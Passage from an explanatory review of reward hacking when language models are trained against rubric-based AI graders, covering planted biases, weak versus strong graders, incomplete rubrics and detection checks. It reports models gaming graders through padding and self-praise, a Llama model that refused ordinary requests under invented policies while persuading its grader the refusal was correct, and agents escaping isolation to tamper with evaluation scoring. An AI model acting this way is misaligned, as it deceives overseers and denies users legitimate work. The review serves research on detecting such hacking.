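More data delays the fall, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the people. The improvement that optimisation can achieve grows roughly in line with

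$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is how far the model may move from its starting point. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further brings no benefit and may do harm. By this formula, using a million comparisons instead of a thousand raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. A grader that works from a prompt doesn't learn from comparisons in this way, so its developer can't even buy that much.

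Gao and colleagues also warned that a capable enough model might produce answers that manipulate the grader, and that their formulas might then no longer hold. Their experiments didn't cover this case, and they thought the models of 2022 were too weak for it.

### Planting a known bias

With a real grader, nobody can observe quality and bias separately. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a bias of known size. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two graders. One scores each answer from 0 to 1 by a rubric. The other checks only whether the answer has a particular feature, and if it does, software adds a bonus of 0.5. The model's reward is the total, but the researchers track the two parts separately.

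The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on prompts from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, an instruction-following data set. On each data set, they separately tested four planted biases, each based on one feature: certain words or phrases, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. This made eight settings.

Wang and colleagues considered hacking to have begun when the bonus lifted the average reward well above the rubric score and the feature was also common among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for "well above" and "common" and used the starting step that came up most often.

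| Data set | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio of 0.5 means the odds of finding it in a good answer were half the odds of finding it in a bad one.

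Hacking began early when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, or slightly more common in good ones. In those cases, ordinary training did not discourage the feature, and the bonus soon made it more frequent. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers, so the rubric score discouraged it at first, and hacking took at least four times as long to begin as it did with words or tone.

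This pattern makes sense, but it rests on six runs and a noisy measurement. For example, the odds ratio for the fixed layout was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The ratios above 1 are so close to 1 that they show little more than that the feature didn't conflict with good answers.

In the other two settings, a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench, the model never hacked. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the model to come across them before training ended. If so, longer training could have produced hacking in all eight settings.

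Once hacking had begun, it seemed to spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time, the tone 99% of the time, the self-praise 95% of the time and the layout 66% of the time. During training on HealthBench, the share of top-scoring answers containing the favoured phrases rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share using the layout took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

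Shrinking the bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. On HealthBench, the phrases took hold at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5, and step 133 with 0.3. Halving a grader's bias may therefore only delay hacking.

#### What the hacking cost

The table shows how the models trained on HealthBench prompts scored on HealthBench afterwards.

| | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
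| Trained with no planted bias | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for certain phrases | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for a warm tone | 43.2 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Even a seemingly harmless preference for certain phrases or a warm tone cancelled most of the benefit of training. Self-praise began latest and did the most damage, leaving the model worse than before training. The models trained on VerInstruct did worse still. On a separate test of instruction following, all three of those that exploited the grader's mistakes scored below the untrained model.

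Someone relying on a general benchmark could easily have missed this. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chatbots' answers, the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's grader may reward some of the same habits.

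The planted bonus is worth half the rubric scale, probably much more than most real biases. Real biases also overlap and are harder to describe than "contains this phrase". CHERRL is good evidence about how hacking starts and spreads, but not about how soon a developer should expect it with an ordinary grader.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the mistakes graders make on their own instead of adding artificial ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model that costs substantially more to run, and kept everything else the same. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject.

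To measure hacking, they looked at the criteria the model had just started to get credit for. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, u_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $u_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. Suppose the grader newly credits an answer to the ibuprofen question with warning of kidney harm (5 points), naming an alternative (3) and advising the patient to see a doctor (2). If the panel rejects only the alternative, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

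The first two columns of figures in this table are shares of all criteria, measured on answers from before training.

| Grader and subject | Over-credited | Wrongly rejected | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
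| gpt-oss-120b, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the answers didn't contain, according to all three panel members. A stronger grader made hacking much less common, but about a fifth of its new credit was still wrong.

#### How to read the exploitation rate

A high exploitation rate doesn't prove that the model is exploiting anything. Consider a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and suppose that the answers always meet the same 60% of criteria and never improve. If the grader's errors are random, some criteria will still switch from rejected to credited between one check and the next:

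- Met criteria that the grader missed last time and credits now make up 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.4% of all criteria.
- Unmet criteria that it rejected last time and credits now make up 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 6.4%.

The exploitation rate would be 6.4/11.8, or 54%, even though the model had learned nothing. The rate can also rise when real improvement slows down, because a smaller share of the new credit is then deserved.

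Random errors can't keep pushing up the total reward, though, because about as many criteria lose credit as gain it. A grader that is always too generous by the same amount can't either, because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias shifts the reward curve without changing its shape. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. That widening gap is better evidence of hacking than the exploitation rate alone.

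HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, gave similar results. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. By this measure, training with even the weak grader left the model better than it started, and stopping at step 200 would have avoided the loss.

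Larger models exploited the weak grader too. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. The panel did judge the larger models' answers to be better. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that a larger model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

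#### Three kinds of over-crediting

The wrongly credited criteria in these four runs fall into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial matches (36.0%).** The answer has only some of the things that the criterion asks for.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The grader fills in something that the answer never states. An answer that calls ibuprofen "not ideal for you" gets credit for warning of kidney harm.
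- **Near misses (29.4%).** The answer says something related but different, such as naming naproxen as the safer alternative.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of kinds was almost the same for both graders and barely changed during training. The model being trained seems to have exploited the same kinds of mistakes more often, rather than finding new kinds. A developer can therefore sample the grader's mistakes before training to see which kinds are likely to multiply. However, the categories are broad, so they could hide changes in what the answers said.

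Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The panel's unanimous rejections and gpt-oss-120b both had a macro-F1 of about 0.80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The gap on fixed answers was only four to six points, but one grader's exploitation rate climbed throughout training while the other's stayed low. Each main setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance, but the pattern was the same in both subjects.

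### Graders that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether it also helps for a grader to reason before it scores. Their reference grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to give the same scores, either directly or after reasoning. These smaller graders then supplied the rewards for training three other models, including Llama-3.1-8B. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored those three models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

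Models learned to hack every grader that scored without reasoning, whether the grader had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger graders, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the fall.

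Liu and colleagues also gave the 14-billion-parameter grader a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, both while the grader was learning and while it supplied rewards. The rubrics made the grader agree more closely with gpt-oss-120b, but the models trained with it still learned to hack it.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter graders that reasoned before grading seemed to solve the problem. The scores of models trained with them kept rising, both from their own grader and from the reference grader, gpt-oss-120b. The reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply.

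When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama model had learned to decline ordinary requests for invented reasons and to add text that persuaded its grader that declining was the correct response. It did so consistently in more than 100 answers they checked by hand. The deception also worked on gpt-oss-120b.

Misleading the grader also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, which uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Both the grader and the grading method differed from those used in training. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning grader that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by misleading the grader.

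Gao and colleagues had set this danger aside in 2022. It arose even in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, through enough attempts and a reward for the ones that worked, without any need for the model to plan. The other two models trained in the same way scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

Using a grader that reasons was not enough to produce even this misleading success. gpt-oss-120b rated models trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning grader worse as training went on, though the decline was smaller than with the non-reasoning version. Ratings also declined with 4- and 8-billion-parameter graders that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning only, without first imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

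### Why agreement on fixed answers was a poor guide

Before using the graders in training, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each one agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of 738 examples. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Grader | Agreement | Later reference score of the models trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
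| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 85.9 | became very high, with deceptive answers from Llama |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 89.3 | became very high |

The grader with the best agreement was hacked in a way that gpt-oss-120b could detect. Training with the grader that had the lowest agreement produced a model that gpt-oss-120b rated very highly. A developer could not have predicted either result from the agreement column.

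One reason is that the test answers came from ordinary models, which rarely write anything like the answers that training eventually finds. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 contains a trick that earns full marks, a set of 738 answers has about a 7% chance of including one, and a single mistake would hardly change the average.

Another reason is that agreement can't reveal a mistake that both graders make. If the small grader and gpt-oss-120b both give a deceptive answer a 9, the test counts this as perfect agreement. The graders that imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have picked up its blind spots along with its judgment. A model that learned to exploit the small grader would then have learned to exploit the large one too. The graders that didn't reason probably had more blind spots that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so their failures were easier to see. This explanation is a guess, but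 it fits the finding that the imitation stage made the difference. Because both graders can make the same mistake, a rising reference score doesn't prove that a model is improving.

This casts some doubt on the reassuring result from Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where gpt-oss-120b was the strong grader. In those experiments it checked specific criteria, while Liu and colleagues had it give one overall score, which probably leaves more room for persuasion. But Mahmoud and colleagues also never tested it against a model that had learned to deceive a close imitation of it.

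Other experiments have also found that a grader's accuracy on tests can be a poor guide to how well it trains a model. *R-Align* (2026) compares two graders with similar accuracy on three standard benchmarks. Each grader was used to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, one copy kept improving while the other's scores collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that in creative writing, reasoning graders are more accurate than direct ones on fixed answers, but training with direct graders often leads to a higher reference score.

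A grader's agreement with human labels on a small sample may not predict its agreement on a larger one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports on a grading prompt that was adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time.

Accuracy has been a better guide in some settings. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on using four different sources of reward to train an agent to do tasks on a phone.

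| Source of the reward | Accuracy on fixed examples | Easy tasks the trained agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but when GPT-5.2 marked a task as complete it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The small advantage for GPT-5.2 fits the idea that over-crediting does more harm than strictness, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

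*QUBRIC* (2026) reports a different kind of counterexample, in which training with each of three graders produced models of comparable quality, even though one grader was much smaller than the others. The paper's explanation is that a grader's general ability matters less than how reliably it applies a given rubric.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. A phone either has the right alarm set or it doesn't, so an agent has little to gain from persuasive writing. A short story or an open-ended reply gives a model far more ways to influence the grader. Testing a grader against fixed answers is still an easy way to rule out bad ones, and the most useful figure from such a test is the over-crediting rate. For open-ended tasks, a good result is not enough to show that the grader will stay reliable through a long training run.

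The models in these experiments could learn about their graders only by trial and error, but agents with tools can investigate their graders directly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate during a security evaluation, according to METR (2026), and many of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

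## What training does when the definition is incomplete

Even a perfect grader can reward the worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. Without its penalty for a false safety claim, the ibuprofen rubric gives points only for warning of kidney harm (5), naming an alternative (3) and advising the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist (2). Answer A, which is safe but names no alternative, earns 7 out of 10. Answer B earns 10 despite its dangerous claim, the same score as answer C, which contains no false claims.

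In a GRPO group that includes the nearly empty answer D, these rewards give the four answers the same advantages as when the rubric had the penalty but the grader missed the false claim. A missing criterion affects training in the same way as a grader that never notices the fault, except that a better grader won't help.

### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in the medical model they had trained with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger of their two graders. Their reference panel compared the trained model's answers to 500 prompts with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

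The panel also scored the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The changes in the table come from unrounded scores.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

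The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more false claims. As answers met more of the criteria that require content, they made more claims, but the share that were false hardly changed, so most of the extra errors seem to come from the greater number of claims.

Overall quality fell less when a stronger grader supplied the reward. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by about 1 point with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Some of the remaining fall could be due to gpt-oss-120b's mistakes, since about a fifth of its new credit was wrong. But those mistakes can't explain why the panel itself, when it had the rubric, preferred the trained model.

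### Why the rubrics favour adding content

Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a certain format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the other group of criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are probably the easiest way to earn points, because the same stock sentence can be added to almost any medical answer.

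Unwanted content is harder to list than wanted content because there is so much more of it. A good reply about ibuprofen needs three things, but a bad one could make many false claims, such as that food protects the kidneys, that the gel never reaches the bloodstream, or that only people over 65 are at risk. A rubric could penalise all of these and still miss the false claim the model ends up writing. Some faults aren't in any one sentence, as when ten correct but irrelevant paragraphs make the warning hard to find.

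The effect on the optimiser is easy to see for a single added sentence. Suppose the sentence has a probability $p$ of meeting a new criterion with weight $w$, and a probability $e$ of containing a fault with penalty $v$. The expected change in the points earned is

$$\Delta = p\,w - e\,v$$

If the rubric doesn't mention the fault, $v$ is 0, so adding the sentence cannot lower the expected score. The model gains by writing until it runs out of things that might earn credit or reaches its length limit.

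*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this incentive without training, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changes on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the rubric without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
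| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The needless test didn't lower the score because no criterion penalized it. An answer could even lose its most important advice and still score higher by naming one more item. This is good evidence that the rubrics reward padding, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in quality after training comes from that.

### How well the evidence supports this explanation

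Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence about the cause comes from single training runs, and they acknowledge that it is correlational. Length, the number of claims and the share of inclusion criteria met rose together, so the data can't show which one drove the others.

They also compared the two models on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight rewards inclusion and 22.5% penalises errors or unwanted content. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, which they see as consistent with the better balance. But the model had been trained on the other rubrics, and HealthBench's rubrics weren't used in training or in the rubric-free scores, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall. A more likely reason is that the trained model's answers to these questions were shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

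#### The preferences of rubric-free graders

Grading without a rubric isn't neutral either. For this kind of grading, Mahmoud and colleagues prompted the graders to score conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they penalize the style that the trained model had learned.

The choice of prompt can greatly change the results. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on the same medical data and reused this rubric-free prompt with GPT-5.4 as the grader. One of their experimental models wrote answers almost three times as long as the original's. GPT-5.4 preferred it to the original 20.7% of the time with this prompt and 88.6% of the time with a different rubric-free prompt.

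With the ordinary rubric reward, the trained model won only 3.1% of the time under the first prompt. It had learned to finish its answer, sign off, and then start answering the same question again. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how this model did under the second prompt, which would have been the most useful check on the reversal.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives stronger evidence that the reversal in medicine is real, because it doesn't depend on rubric-free grading alone. The paper trained Qwen3-4B three times on medical rubrics. The model's average score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' shared criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

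The paper also shows that the reversal doesn't happen in every subject. Two graders compared the models' answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each grader preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

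The graders reached almost opposite conclusions about the same science answers. DeepSeek judged the extra completeness worth the length, and Luna did not. Neither is obviously wrong, because a researcher surveying a field may want much more detail than a student with one question. Rubric-free grading is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't settle which answer is better when graders disagree about how much to include.

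#### Experiments that change the reward

Heavier penalties did little to solve the problem, which suggests that the balance of weights was not the main cause. When Ryu and colleagues raised the weight of the existing criteria against unwanted content, the trained model's win rate over the original rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, one requiring every part to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, gave a win rate of 4.3%. The win rate reached 68.0% when the reward instead depended partly on the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct.

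These results support the point about unlisted faults more than the point about weights. A heavier penalty for a listed fault does nothing to prevent unlisted ones. The two general criteria covered far more, but each was a single yes/no verdict, so an answer that had failed one could add more padding without further penalty. Checking every sentence penalizes that extra padding too.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the larger problem is adding up points for each criterion, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing a vital one. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they converted the verdicts into a reward. The table shows the scores on the physicians' shared criteria.

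| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| The same, plus one criterion about answering what was asked | 34.2 |
| Original criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the original rubric | 36.7 |

How the scores are added up clearly matters, but so does the missing criterion, which recovered nearly as much of the loss as grouping did. It carried at least a fifth as much weight as all the original criteria combined, which may be why it helped more than the general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added. Combining the missing criterion with the overall score raised the result to 44.1, still 10 points below the untrained model. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, but neither accounts for the whole fall, and length alone explains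 very little of it.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also be incomplete because its criteria are so easy to meet that they don't separate excellent answers from good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors in the reward do the most harm among answers of this quality.

Their argument ranks the starting model's answers from 0 to 1 by the score they receive. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality, also ranked from 0 to 1, of the answer whose score ranks at $u$. If the scores are perfect, $q(u) = u$. Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, if it works ideally, multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The trained model's average quality is then

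$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

which is also its chance of beating an answer from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores supplies 63% of the trained model's answers and the bottom half supplies less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking the bottom half therefore hardly matter.

The formula gives the following values of $W$ when the scores rank everything correctly, reverse the order of the worst half, or reverse the order of the best half.

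| Drift penalty | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ (light optimisation) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ (heavy optimisation) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Under light optimisation, the three rewards look almost equally good. As optimisation gets heavier, reversing the ranking of the best half makes quality rise slightly and then fall, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues also find that ranking only the top 10% correctly is nearly as good as ranking everything correctly, once the model has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

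The theory assumes that the score depends only on quality and that there are no ties. Real rubrics break both assumptions. Answers B and C differ in quality but get the same score, and a longer answer can outscore an equally good short one. The formula also depends on which answers score highest, deservedly or not, so giving full marks to a dangerous answer like B does more harm than ranking two excellent answers in the wrong order.

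#### Writing criteria from strong answers

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for improving a rubric:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the question alone.
2. A grader scores a pool of answers from strong models using that rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to capture the differences between them.
4. The grader scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats with the new top two.

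One question describes a girl with double vision, severe chills and a history of pain near the inner corner of her eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric added criteria for requesting an urgent scan and for mentioning other nerves the clot could affect. One answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the other 22.

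To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same base model. The "good" answers in the table came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The "excellent" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they came from 16 leading models.

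| Rubric | Win rate on health questions | HealthBench score | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Revised with one excellent pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Revised with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
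| Revised with four excellent, varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The last two columns show how often the rubric picked the same answer as GPT-4.1, with ties counted as wrong. Excellent pairs mostly improved accuracy on strong answers, as the theory suggests. The varied pairs fit the theory less well because they produced the best model without the highest accuracy on strong answers, but that small difference could be chance. In longer runs, models trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained with the best rubrics didn't decline until late in training.

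GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect its own biases. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both roles to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge. The HealthBench scores are a partial check, but most of that benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward a response for what it includes.

The results show that training with rubrics can improve answers even when the judge doesn't see the rubric. The untrained model won 10.8% of its health comparisons, and training with even the simplest rubric doubled that rate. Mahmoud and colleagues started with a model that already gave reasonable answers, so making its answers more complete probably helped less, and padding them probably hurt more.

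Comparing excellent answers also supplies fewer of the missing penalties than comparing good ones. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the revisions by type, 56.5% of the new penalties and prohibitions came from pairs of good answers and 43.5% from pairs of excellent ones. Excellent answers contain fewer mistakes to learn from. Two excellent replies about ibuprofen might lead to a criterion about the right dose of paracetamol, but neither would contain the claim that water makes ibuprofen safe, so answer B would still get full marks. To find that gap, the rubric writer also needs to read bad answers that score well, especially those that the model starts to produce during training.

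## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A developer can't detect reward hacking from the training reward, because the reward rises whether the answers improve or the model learns to exploit the grader. Detecting it requires a measurement that training doesn't optimise.

### Checks by a reference grader

The most common way to measure reward hacking is to have a reference grader, preferably from a different company, score the model's answers at regular intervals. *Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, which makes it too expensive for scoring every training answer but affordable for occasional checks.

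Qwen3-8B was trained on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference grader both scored its answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, using rubrics written by physicians. Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%.

The reference score fell further in a run on science prompts, from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in that run, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

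How the two scores change during training is more informative than the size of the gap between them. If the training grader always scores answers 30 points higher than the reference grader, training still favours the answers that the reference grader scores highest. A gap that grows from 5 points to 20 while the reference score falls is more worrying, even though it is smaller, because a constant difference in strictness can't make a gap grow. In the medical run, the gap grew from 29 points to 44.

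Divergence still doesn't prove hacking, because the reference grader's own errors may change as the answers change. For example, a reference grader that penalizes long answers would give falling scores to a model whose answers were getting longer and more useful. It is worse to miss real hacking, which happens when the same trick raises both graders' scores, as it did with the deceptive Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained.

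Checking a reference grader against experts only partly removes this doubt. Mahmoud and colleagues made this check, but on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against any of the graders in the study. Each member of their panel also agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, though some of that agreement could come from shared mistakes.

The reference grader can also expose faults in the rubric, but only if it scores some answers without the rubric or with one that somebody else wrote. Both checks are worth running, since grading a few hundred answers every 20 or 50 steps takes little compute compared with training.

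The reference scores also help a developer decide which version of the model to keep. Picking the best of 30 saved versions is a mild form of optimisation, so the developer should test the chosen version on new prompts. This selection is a far weaker form of optimisation than training on the reference grader's scores, which would make that grader another target for reward hacking.

### Expert review of samples

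People can catch tricks that fool every grader. Liu and colleagues found their model's deception by reading its answers. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, citing an invented policy against writing essays. It then wrote a line suggesting that its answer had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and spelled out the policy. gpt-oss-120b treated the policy as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9, although anyone reading the answer would have noticed that there was no essay.

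People can also judge fairly consistently how far a known trick has spread. Five of the researchers behind CHERRL, the training environment with planted biases, rated the trick as absent, emerging or dominant in each of 120 answers, without knowing which training step the answer came from. Wang and colleagues report that any two raters agreed 85% of the time on average. But the raters knew which trick to look for, and finding an unknown one is much harder.

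Wang and colleagues advise reviewers to compare the latest high-scoring answers with early ones to find a suspicious change. Reviewers should then measure how common the change is at widely spaced steps and read more closely around the point where it starts to spread. They also need to know the subject. A missing essay is obvious to anyone, but it may take a pharmacist to notice that drinking water doesn't make ibuprofen safe for a patient with kidney disease.

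### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a check that needs no other grader. It tests whether the model has learned to answer without the rubric the way it would if it could see the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt, ask it to meet the criteria without mentioning them, and sample 10 answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt. Take the logarithm of each token's probability and average over the answer, giving $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$.
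3. Remove the rubric and repeat the calculation for the same answers, giving $\ell_{\text{plain}}$.
4. Average the difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{plain}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt. If the two averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.4. Suppose the model recommends paracetamol only when the rubric requires an alternative painkiller. As training makes that recommendation more probable without the rubric, $\Delta$ rises towards 0. If the model instead learns to add reassuring sentences that fool the grader, $\Delta$ stops rising or falls.

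In each of the four main training runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The timing of the peak is more useful than the correlation, because any two measures that rise early in training will be correlated. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score rose until or nearly until the end of the run, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

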